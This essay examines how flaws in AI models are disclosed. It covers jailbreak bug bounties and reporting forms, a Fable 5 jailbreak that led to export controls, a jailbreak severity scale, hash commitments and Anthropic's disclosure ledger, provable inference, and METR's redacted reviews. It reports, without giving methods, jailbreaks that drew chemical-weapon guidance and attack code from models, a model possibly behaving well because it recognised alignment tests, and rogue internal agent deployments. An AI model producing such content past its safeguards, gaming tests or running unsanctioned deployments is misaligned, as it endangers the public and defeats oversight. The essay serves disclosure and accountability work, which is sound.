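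OpenAI had not shortened the time to a fix when it released GPT-2, but the benefit of secrecy had shrunk as other groups built similar models. Staged release gave outside researchers several months to test successive versions, which was useful. But it was closer to a cautious product launch than to a private bug report, because OpenAI was holding back its own tool, not a flaw that someone else could repair.

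The analogy fitted better in 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* compares the two cases and points out that Anthropic had thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers as evidence. Vendors could patch those flaws, and every patch they released during the delay made the model less useful to attackers. Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* reports that Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public about two months after its partners first got access. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, saw a repeat of the 2019 publicity routine, in which a lab calls a model too dangerous to release and soon sells it with some guardrails added. The delay still had a clearer purpose than the one in 2019, but maintainers had patched only a small share of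 the reported flaws by May, so it improved safety less than it might have.

### How far the security analogy holds

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and that this happens more often than with published software flaws. AI often imitates people, so misuse tends to exploit social habits instead of faulty code. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive by phone. Most people rely on familiar voices, and a warning to distrust them would burden every honest caller. Detection software could help, but someone would have to monitor private calls to use it.

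Hall and colleagues are more favourable to the analogy, pointing out that software companies also warned that openness would ruin innovation, and that the industry survived. Security engineers normally state which attacks a system doesn't protect against, and AI developers could do the same. For example, a lab can warn customers that a filter doesn't cover a certain language, without publishing a working attack. Attackers would learn where to look, but customers would know not to rely on the filter for that language.

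They also describe a case in which disclosure helped even though no complete fix existed. Companies and governments used to publish "anonymised" records, including film-viewing histories and census data, believing that nobody could identify the people in them. From the late 1990s, researchers showed how to identify them. Nobody could recall the published data, and no technique has since provided perfect anonymity, but organisations became more careful about releasing such records. The rule for counting attacks leaves out this benefit because it depends only on how long a repair takes. People who learn that something is unsafe can stop using it, which is a good reason to tell a hospital about a weakness in its AI system. Publishing a recipe for a weapon doesn't have this benefit, since potential victims have nothing to stop using.

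Hall and colleagues also identify problems that software security has seldom faced. A program's code is usually separate from its users' private data, while a model's behaviour depends on its training data, so a lab that opens everything to inspection may expose personal records. Publishing the measure that a system optimises can make the system worse, because people start to game the measure. Models may also learn from published descriptions of their own tests.

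Someone who finds a flaw may not know whom they should warn. People normally report a browser bug to the company that makes the browser. But if a model can be made to recite private documents from its training data, the developer, the owner of the documents and the people named in them all have a claim to know, and their interests may conflict. The developer may want time to write a filter, while someone whose medical record is in the data may want to know immediately.

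## How outsiders report flaws in AI models

In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a researcher who tests AI safeguards, reported finding a universal jailbreak in a model from xAI, a frontier lab that now operates as SpaceXAI. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. The company's bug bounty excluded problems with models but gave an email address for reporting them. Barton-Cooper wrote to that address and attached screenshots, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (2026), the only response was an automated reply.

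A software vendor that ignored a report like this would risk having the flaw published. Barton-Cooper could not responsibly make that threat, because publishing the jailbreak would have made it available to anyone who wanted a weapon. So xAI faced no consequences for its silence, at least until the essay appeared ten months later. This is the finder's account of a single report, but reporting a serious jailbreak to other labs involves similar problems.

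| Step | Software flaw | Serious jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Where to send it | The vendor's security contact, or CERT/CC if nobody answers | A closed bounty, a form, an email address or a feedback button, depending on the lab |
| Who grades it | Often the vendor, but a common public scale exists | The lab, mostly on criteria that outsiders can't see |
| Who else hears of it | Other affected vendors, often through a coordinator | Often unclear |
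| How the lab or vendor fixes it | A patch | A new filter or further training |
| When the finder may publish | After a patch or a deadline | Often only with the lab's consent |

### Where to send a report

Formal channels for reporting jailbreaks are recent. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (August 2024) reported that no technology company yet had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers.

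In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They took the companies from lists by the research firm Gartner, then searched bounty platforms, the web and the companies' own sites for any way to report a flaw. They found none at 96 companies (36%). Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. The researchers also sorted the companies into three profiles.

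| Profile | Companies | Approach to AI flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | State which AI flaws they accept, or offer a separate channel for them |
| Silent | 115 | Accept security reports but have no AI rules of their own |
| Restrictive | 103 | Have no channel at all (96) or refuse reports about AI (7) |

The 36% figure makes frontier labs look worse than they are. Only 8% of companies that provide models lacked a channel, compared with 68% of those that sell data science platforms. Some companies also accept reports that their policies don't mention. For example, the maker of the coding tool Cursor had patched a flaw in its AI agent although its policy didn't mention AI. The researchers read only public documents, so they couldn't assess the private bounties through which the largest labs handle many jailbreaks.

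A company that has a channel for reporting AI flaws may still not accept reports of jailbreaks. Of the eleven policies that mentioned jailbreaks, only three accepted reports of them. Companies were more willing to accept reports of threats to their own property. Nine of the ten policies that mentioned model extraction, in which an attacker copies a company's model, accepted reports of it.

Google was among the most welcoming companies in the study, but it excluded jailbreaks. One of its reasons was that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That reason makes sense only when the user is the person at risk, and someone who jailbreaks a model to get help with a weapon endangers other people.

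Google has also argued that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for such flaws because they need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies on reporting buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and his co-author Adam Gleave, who runs the nonprofit tester FAR.AI, tried them. A thumbs-down button let them label an answer as unsafe, but nobody acknowledged the report. A separate legal form carried a warning that sending it did not guarantee any action. Neither the button nor the form had a place to describe the method behind the answer, which an engineer would need in order to stop it.

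Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Google is probably right that nobody can make a model immune to jailbreaks any time soon, but that is a weak reason to refuse reports of particular ones. Software companies have never removed all their bugs either, but they still fix the ones people report.

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty and handles them in private campaigns for particular kinds of harm. In November 2025 Anthropic had a public form, *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, for universal jailbreaks that produce information about biological threats, and its instructions did not mention a confidentiality agreement. In May 2026 Anthropic also gave an email address for jailbreaks in the rules of its ordinary security bounty, though neither page promised an answer to a jailbreak report. Barton-Cooper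 and Gleave therefore overstate the problem, at least for Anthropic, when they write that a researcher outside a bounty has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. xAI also had an address for jailbreak reports.

### The suspension of Fable 5

A jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had much larger consequences than the one Barton-Cooper reported to xAI. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack.

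On 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic writes only that the government "became aware" of Amazon's report. The think tank CNAS (2026) adds that officials had heard of jailbreaks by several other companies, and that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. It was the first time the government had used such powers to restrict an AI model.

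Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. When it tested the attack demonstration on other models, all of them, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same code. The company still trained a new filter, which it said blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The fix took less than three weeks, which supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's view that a lab can act quickly on a specific report.

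CNAS described the severity of the jailbreak as still contested in late June. For software flaws, people can at least argue over a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Nothing similar existed for jailbreaks, so after the suspension Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, "informational", to CJS-4, "critical", and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions:

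- Capability gain: how far does it take an attacker beyond tools they already have?
- Breadth: for how many different attacks does it work?
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
- Discoverability: how easily can an attacker get hold of the technique?

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise, the four scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors may raise this level, for instance when the lab has no quick fix, but can't lower it.

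Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would now score zero because every security scanner detects the flaw.

By this logic, if Anthropic's tests were right, the attack demonstration that Amazon obtained would probably count as CJS-0. The government would then have restricted a model over a finding that ranks as informational on the developer's own scale. It is sensible to measure what an attacker gains, but Anthropic had just used the same argument to defend itself. A shared scale makes such a dispute easier to follow, but it doesn't settle who should do the scoring.

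The last question on the list creates another problem because a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability. A jailbreak can therefore look less severe because its finder has agreed to stay silent. The lower score is a reasonable estimate of today's risk, but if someone else finds the technique and posts it online, the score rises suddenly, and a lab that gave the first report low priority has lost time it could have used to prepare.

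### Grading and silence in the bounties

The closed bounties leave grading to the lab. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that labs score submissions on criteria researchers never see and have a reason to score them low, since each accepted jailbreak weakens the lab's claim that its safeguards are strong. The published terms of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* are somewhat clearer than this suggests. To earn the full reward, a tester needed one prompt that got the model to answer all five biological safety questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. Testers could understand this requirement without knowing the questions. But OpenAI alone decided what a partial success was worth, and a prompt that got four of the five answered could still be dangerous.

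In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned this bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Accepted applicants still have to sign a confidentiality agreement. Under the April terms, the agreement covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". OpenAI's public pages give no end date for it.

Anthropic's weapons-related bounty was also for invited researchers, with rewards of up to $25,000 in 2025. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote its terms as forbidding participants from disclosing any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without express consent. The embargo in coordinated disclosure has the same initial purpose but is temporary, whereas a finder bound by these terms may never be able to describe a flaw that Anthropic fixed years earlier.

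A universal jailbreak often works on several companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the agreements leave it unclear whether someone who finds one may warn the other companies. Labs can warn each other directly, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has arranged an agreement for sharing such information. But the finder can't tell whether anyone has used that agreement, because the forum's members don't have to publish what they share.

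Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks, announced on the day the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, is much more open. Comparing it with the company's other two bounties helps explain why.

| | Weapons-related bounty | Ordinary security bounty, May 2026 | Cyber jailbreak programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Universal jailbreaks | Flaws in code and infrastructure | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 for cyberattacks |
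| Who can take part | Invited researchers | Most researchers | Anyone |
| Payment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publication | Only with consent, even after a fix | Once Anthropic agrees to the timing | Once Anthropic agrees to the timing |
| Warning other companies | Unclear | Allowed for similar flaws | Allowed |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the closed and open programmes differ because of outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk. After the suspension, Anthropic badly needed to show that it could handle reports of cyber jailbreaks. The timing supports this view, and Anthropic wrote that the events had shown the need for a common way to assess jailbreaks.

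Anthropic seems to have extended its existing rules for software to a new kind of flaw. In its security bounty rules of 7 May, a month before the suspension, it already supported researchers' right to publish and promised never to stop them from reporting similar flaws elsewhere. The suspension probably determined when Anthropic introduced the new terms, but pressure doesn't explain their content.

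The weapons-related programme also began differently, with Anthropic asking researchers to attack filters it had not yet released (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). That is a good reason for confidentiality. The material is more dangerous too, because knowledge of how to make a weapon may be impossible to contain once it gets out. These reasons justify hiding prompts and answers, but they don't explain why a researcher should never be allowed to say that a flaw existed and that the lab fixed it.

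Even the open terms favour Anthropic over the finder. Under the security bounty, researchers may not reveal that a flaw exists until Anthropic gives written permission, and Anthropic has no deadline for giving it. The deadlines Anthropic sets for other vendors generally do not apply to reports that outsiders make to Anthropic.

### One form for many recipients

Someone who finds a flaw and wants to warn several companies has to fill in a separate form for each. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that their forms had 7 to 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Some AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even more didn't know about coordinators such as CERT/CC.

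Shayne Longpre and other researchers criticised this fragmentation in 2025. They favoured defining a flaw broadly, as any behaviour that breaks a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, even if nobody has been harmed yet. The case for a shared place to report flaws is strongest for universal jailbreaks. If someone reports one to a single lab and that lab tells nobody, every other affected model stays exposed. The lab may even benefit if a rival's model remains vulnerable.

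FLARE-AI is an open-source tool built around this argument. It starts with three yes-or-no questions that determine the next step: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. For Barton-Cooper's jailbreak, the answers would probably be no, yes and no, which would lead to questions about how an attacker might use it. If the answer to the last question is yes, the tool directs the reporter to the proper authorities instead, because even keeping the evidence may be a crime.

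The short version of a FLARE-AI report has six required fields, and a detailed one has up to 30. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the exact model version and how the reporter accessed it, since the same model may behave differently on a website and inside another company's product. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a machine-readable file, which the reporter can download without leaving a copy on the server or have the tool send to chosen recipients. When a report names a model, the tool suggests sending it to the model's developer, security teams, incident databases and coordinators such as CERT/CC.

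Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several recipients committed to connecting their systems. The team also asked security researchers to use early versions of the tool to report real flaws they had already found. These sessions exposed ambiguous terms and missing "unknown" options, which the team fixed. But the team gives no figures on how many people have used the finished tool or whether labs fix flaws faster because of it, and lists both questions as future work.

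FLARE-AI would have saved Barton-Cooper the work of contacting other labs and given CERT/CC a copy of the report. But it could not have made xAI answer, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would also grade jailbreaks, warn all affected labs at once, set a limited embargo and publish how long each lab took to fix the jailbreaks. The clearinghouse's records would be a tempting target for attackers, a risk that FLARE-AI reduces by not storing reports centrally. Gleave's organisation tests models for several labs, so he knows the problem well but has a professional interest in how labs treat testers.

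### What a tester's silence is worth

Labs cite outside testing as evidence for their safety claims. In early 2025, for example, Anthropic published the results of a bounty in which 183 active participants tried to get past a prototype filter. An attack counted as universal only if it got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions in detail. Readers could see how many people had tried and how strict the standard was, and attackers learned very little from either number.

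How much such testing should reassure the public depends partly on whether testers who succeed are free to say so. Suppose, using invented numbers, that outsiders see a 50% chance that testers found a universal jailbreak. If testers are free to talk and 80% of such findings would become public, hearing of none lowers that chance to about 17%. If a confidentiality agreement means that only 5% would become public, hearing of none lowers it only to about 49%. Silence from testers bound by such an agreement is therefore almost no evidence that they found nothing.

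A lab's own statement that nobody has bypassed its model's safeguards is some evidence, because a false statement could seriously damage the lab if exposed. But readers also need to know what the lab counts as success and how long people have been trying. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Expert testers were still working on the model, but the public had been able to use it for only about three days before the suspension.

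Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep harmful answers and full prompts secret, but let testers publish a general account once the lab has fixed the flaw or a set period has passed. Governments and other affected labs could learn about the flaw earlier. These terms would let a tester contradict a lab that claimed its safeguards had never failed, without showing anyone how to break them.

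## Proving a hidden finding exists with hash commitments

A tester who can't publish a jailbreak can still arrange to prove, months later, that they had found it. For example, on the day of the report to xAI, Barton-Cooper could have posted a hash commitment, a code of a few dozen characters computed from the text of the jailbreak. Nobody could have worked out the jailbreak from the code, but anyone who later saw the text could have checked that it matched. Since April 2026, Anthropic has published thousands of hash commitments to support its claims about software flaws that it can't yet describe. Labs could also use them for safety tests.

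### How a commitment works

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short code, the hash. SHA-3 is a widely used family of hash functions. Its 224-bit version always produces 56 characters, and changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different hash. To commit to a finding, a researcher takes five steps:

1. Write the finding in a file.
2. Add a long random string to the file.
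3. Compute the file's hash.
4. Publish the hash where other people will keep dated copies of it.
5. When secrecy is no longer necessary, publish the file, including the random string, so that anyone can recompute the hash and compare.

A commitment has to be hiding, meaning that nobody can learn the text from the hash, and binding, meaning that the researcher can't later produce a different text with the same hash. With the 224-bit version, finding two texts that share a hash would take about 2¹¹² attempts. A computer that tried a quadrillion texts a second would need roughly 160 billion years.

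Without the random string, a short text is easy to guess. Suppose a lab commits to the sentence "The model scored 37 out of 100." A reader who guesses the wording can hash all 101 versions, one for each possible score, and see which hash matches. A laptop does this in well under a second. If the lab adds 32 random characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, the reader has to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ strings for every score.

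A researcher can do the last step privately by showing the file to one evaluator, who checks it against the published hash and keeps the file confidential. This would suit a jailbreak that may never be safe to publish.

### Fifteen hashes for thousands of flaws

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), published the same day, reported that the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, and that Anthropic had used it to identify thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities. Over 99% of these had no patch yet, so the company thought it irresponsible to publish the details.

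Outsiders could examine a few patched flaws in full. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash machines remotely. Another gave an attacker complete control of a FreeBSD file server. For some of the rest, Carlini and colleagues published 15 SHA-3 hashes, acknowledging that their claims were otherwise difficult to verify. The topics of the hidden documents included browser attacks, a way past a smartphone's lock screen and flaws in cryptography libraries. The company promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, but it didn't say when it had reported each one, so readers couldn't work out the deadlines.

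Fifteen files can't establish that there are thousands of flaws. The larger figure relied on the model's own severity ratings and on a sample of 198 reports, in which outside contractors gave the same rating as the model 89% of the time. The sample wasn't random, because Anthropic sent the most severe-looking bugs for human review.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the hidden files "could be empty". The files can't all be empty, since identical files have identical hashes and the 15 hashes differ, but they could contain nonsense.

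| Claim | What the hash proves | What else a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic had this text by a certain date | Yes | A dated copy of the hash that someone else kept |
| The text hasn't changed since | Yes | The text itself |
| The flaw is real | Nothing | A maintainer who reproduces or patches it |
| The flaw is severe | Nothing | An independent rating |
| There are no other flaws | Nothing | Access to the full list |
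| Anthropic will reveal the text | Nothing | A deadline, and people who notice if it passes |

A lab could also abuse commitments by publishing one hash for "the model is safe" and another for "the model is dangerous", then revealing whichever turned out to be right. Readers can spot this only if every hash stays on public record, including those whose text the lab never reveals.

### The disclosure ledger

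Anthropic started such a record on 22 May, a ledger that lists a hash for each flaw the company has reported or plans to report. Each entry becomes more detailed as the flaw moves through disclosure.

| Stage | What the ledger shows |
|---|---|
| Before the maintainer knows | Hash and commitment date |
| After Anthropic sends the report | Status, severity ratings and discovery date as well |
| After the disclosure window closes | Identifier, project and type of flaw, with a link to the full text behind the hash |
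| If Anthropic withdraws the entry before revealing it | Hash and commitment date, struck through |

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a hash. The hashed document includes a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings at the time. If a reviewer later changes a rating, readers can see both versions. The list of fields doesn't include a random string. The omission hardly matters for a detailed report, because anyone who could guess the exact text would already know the flaw. But Anthropic leaves unknown fields blank, so a sparse entry would be easier to guess, and adding a random string would take almost no effort.

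The commitment dates don't prove when Anthropic had a finding, because they come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. The oldest independent copy of the page that contains the hash is better evidence.

Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, and the count has since more than tripled.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
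| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%. Over the same period, the number of possible flaws Anthropic hadn't reported grew from about 21,400 to about 32,900, although many of these will turn out to be duplicates or false alarms.

Anthropic attributes the gap to the time people need to check what the models find. Six outside security firms reproduce each bug they receive, rate its severity and write a report for the maintainer. By November they had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% as real. That rate includes bugs someone had already reported and bugs the maintainer is unlikely to fix. It also doesn't apply to most of the reports maintainers received. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 without the firms' review, in some cases because maintainers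 had asked for unchecked findings.

The November update lowered three of the previous month's totals, including the number of flaws reported, after Anthropic found that many of its reports were duplicates. The hashes had committed Anthropic to the wording of each duplicate, but they couldn't show that two differently worded reports described the same flaw.

### VulnCheck's checks

The security company VulnCheck checked the ledger in June and again around the start of September. Patrick Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reports that in June, ten flaws were still hidden past the 90-day deadline, with 168 more due within a month. The ledger had not changed in nearly three weeks. It listed only 27 fixed flaws, although Anthropic had cited 88 with advisories, and it left out the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had publicised in April. That flaw was on the list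 by November.

VulnCheck had more data to analyze after a large update in late August. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 2,736 entries, of which 202 were fixed and 245 withdrawn. Anthropic's dashboard instead listed 421 flaws as patched. Maintainers had patched 18 of the revealed flaws before Anthropic reported them. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high.

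Garrity concluded that the published figures "just don't reconcile". He doubted Anthropic's claim at the time that 91.4% of reviewed findings were real, because withdrawn entries outnumbered fixed flaws. He also cited the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl. Of five findings that Mythos reported in curl, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability.

Some of these discrepancies have innocent explanations. Anthropic withdraws an entry when it retracts a finding, but also when the flaw was already known or when an edit to the text produces a new hash. The number of withdrawals is therefore a poor measure of false alarms. But when Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders see only a struck-through hash and can't tell which reason applied. The dashboard also counts patches for flaws whose details are still under embargo, which may explain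 part of the difference between 421 and 202.

The 18 early patches suggest that other people had found the same flaws, or that maintainers had fixed them during routine work. This supports the claim that Claude finds real bugs. It also shows the drawback of queuing reports, because others could make the findings Anthropic was holding. A hash can show who had a finding first, but it doesn't protect anyone while the report is in the queue.

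The disagreement over severity is harder to dismiss. Anthropic says that maintainers apply project-specific rules that Claude doesn't know. The outside firms, which do consider that context, agreed exactly with 88% of Claude's ratings in November. But of the 302 reviewed flaws that Claude rated critical, the firms agreed on only 170 (56%) and moved most of the others down one level, to high. So Garrity has a fair complaint that the ledger omits the measurements behind each rating, which would let readers see why the assessors disagreed.

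Better support for the April claims came from people who had used the model. Quartz reports that Palo Alto Networks and Mozilla, which both had access, publicly credited Mythos with finding more vulnerabilities than their standard processes could have. Together with 629 patches, this makes it very likely that the model finds many serious flaws, though the exact number of critical ones remains uncertain.

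### Committing to safety tests

A lab could make the same kind of commitment before it tests a model. Suppose it plans eight tests. For each one, it writes down the task, the model version, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the score that would count as dangerous. It adds a fresh random string to each plan and publishes the eight hashes. After testing, it commits to all eight results in the same way, before anyone decides which to include in the system card. If the card then reports six results, readers know that two are missing and can hold the omission against the lab.

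With thousands of results, a hash tree makes checking easier. For example, with eight results, the lab hashes each one, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. It repeats the pairing to get two hashes and then a single root, which it publishes. To prove that result 3 was in the tree, the lab reveals that result and three hashes: the one for result 4, the combined one for results 1 and 2, and the combined one for results 5 to 8. A reader can recompute the root from these without seeing any other result. For a tree of 1,024 results, ten hashes are enough.

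The root hash alone doesn't reveal how many results the tree contains. To show that it dropped none, a lab can number the results and publish the tree's whole bottom row of hashes. Anyone can then rebuild the root, count the entries and see which results the lab never revealed. A third-party evaluator with access to the private results can check them all against their hashes and see whether the unpublished ones are worse than the lab implied.

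A dishonest lab could still run the tests privately, fix whatever looked bad and register the plan only once it knew the results. It could also register only easy tests. An evaluator can make both tricks harder by choosing some of the tests and keeping them secret until the lab has committed to a model.

### Proving which model gave the answer

Committing to a model means hashing its weights. Tinfoil (2026), for example, offers a tool that builds a hash tree over a model's weight files and publishes the root. Anyone can check the root if the weights are public. Frontier labs keep their weights private, so an outsider who tests a model over the internet can't tell whether the answers come from the weights the lab committed to.

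A cryptographic proof called a zkSNARK can close this gap. The lab publishes a commitment to the weights, runs the model and produces a short proof that those weights gave a certain output. To make the proof, the lab's software turns the model's arithmetic into a very large set of equations and encodes the numbers in them so that an error anywhere shows up almost everywhere. The checker can then catch a false calculation by testing a few random points, without seeing the weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes packaging many such proofs into a certificate that a model with private weights achieved a stated test result.

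Large models used to make this impractical. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype it built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, and suggests that such proofs could help verify agreements on the pace of AI development. Constantin (2026) says in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that outside evaluators could also use them to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get.

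The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100, a chip that data centres use for AI. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the other costs:

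- Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, once per model, and covers roughly 16 million requests.
- A proof for a 1,024-token request takes up 18.78 MB.
- Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads.
- Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

A company could produce these proofs for a safety test, though doing so for every customer's question would be impractical. At these rates, one H100 would take about 2.6 hours to generate proofs for 1,000 full-length requests, and an evaluator could check them in under five hours.

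FlashProve still has serious limits. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that, by default, each proof covers only one token, the most likely one to follow the text so far. That is enough for a multiple-choice answer but not for a page of instructions. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve also doesn't check the random choices that chatbots usually make between likely words, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short as a complete, shorter one. Anthropic warns that its paper, formal proofs and running code may not match exactly.

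Solberg's rival system, Sable, proves whole replies and can handle up to 16,384 tokens. But it doesn't hide the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a closed model's weights. For now, it suits auditors of open models.

FlashProve and Sable also don't prove the calculation that providers normally run, because both replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic. On two sets of text, the most likely token under FlashProve's version differed from the 16-bit model's in 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. A lab could therefore prove a test result for a model that behaves slightly differently from the one it sells.

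*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes leaving the normal calculation unchanged and checking random samples of it, with an allowance for rounding errors. The guarantee is statistical, and under the default settings a provider could skip almost half of the work on every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the work would require 2,073 samples per reply instead of 315, and proving would take 6.6 times as much computation.

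Confidential computing is another option, in which the chip certifies what code it is running. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that modern processors and some AI chips already have this feature. Song objects that outsiders then have to trust the chip's maker instead of the lab.

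## Independent review with redacted evidence

A cryptographic proof can show which model gave an answer, but many safety claims depend on judgement. To assess whether a lab's monitoring is good enough, or how far AI has sped up its research, someone has to read the internal evidence and interpret it. Labs have begun to let third-party evaluators, most often METR, do this on condition that the lab can remove sensitive passages before publication.

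### From private evidence to public review

In February 2026 Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, along with other internal material. METR assessed the whole argument, including the passages Anthropic planned to leave out of the public version. Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March, and METR reviewed that too. METR (2026) published both reviews and explained how they differed. It advised readers to use the first review, because it covered the report as METR originally received it.

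If readers cannot see the first review, a lab could correct every passage the evaluator criticised and then publish the report with a favourable verdict. Readers had less protection against this in 2025, when METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report. METR (2025) saw redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation. The report and the review both went through several revisions during this process.

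METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6's misaligned actions leading to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. Its main objection was that the model might have behaved well in alignment tests because it recognised them as tests. METR also said it was more confident in the conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

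In the last step, the evaluator tells readers whether the lab removed anything and whether that affected the conclusions. Only someone who has read both versions can do this. After METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed the cuts: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of them had changed METR's conclusions.

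### Who controls the text

Some of METR's earlier agreements required it to submit evaluation reports to the company being evaluated for approval. METR dropped this condition for a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines "rogue deployments", groups of AI agents that run inside a company without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR information about how the company used and monitored AI, and access to its most capable internal model, including the raw text of the model's reasoning.

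METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report that no company could veto. METR concluded that internal agents at the time could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them highly resistant to the companies' countermeasures.

Before approving the use of its information, a company could also leave the pilot without METR disclosing its departure. The public therefore knows of four participants but can't tell whether a fifth company began and withdrew. In Dye's model of disclosure, this kind of doubt lets a firm hide a bad result. METR could remove the doubt by naming the participants at the start, but some companies might then refuse to take part.

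METR also mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies removed other details that supported METR's main claims, and nothing in the text showed readers where.

Labs kept more control in some later work. When METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text for the system card (METR, 2026). Anthropic also supplied most of the evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own.

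METR's approach to risk assessment, which it set out on 14 October, gives it the right to disclose whether the company has redacted anything and whether any finding depends significantly on the missing material. METR relied on this right in the reviews it published in November.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access much like that of its own staff. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company gave them equipment and workspace and encouraged its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risk. These conversations may matter as much as access to documents, since an outsider often doesn't know which document to ask for.

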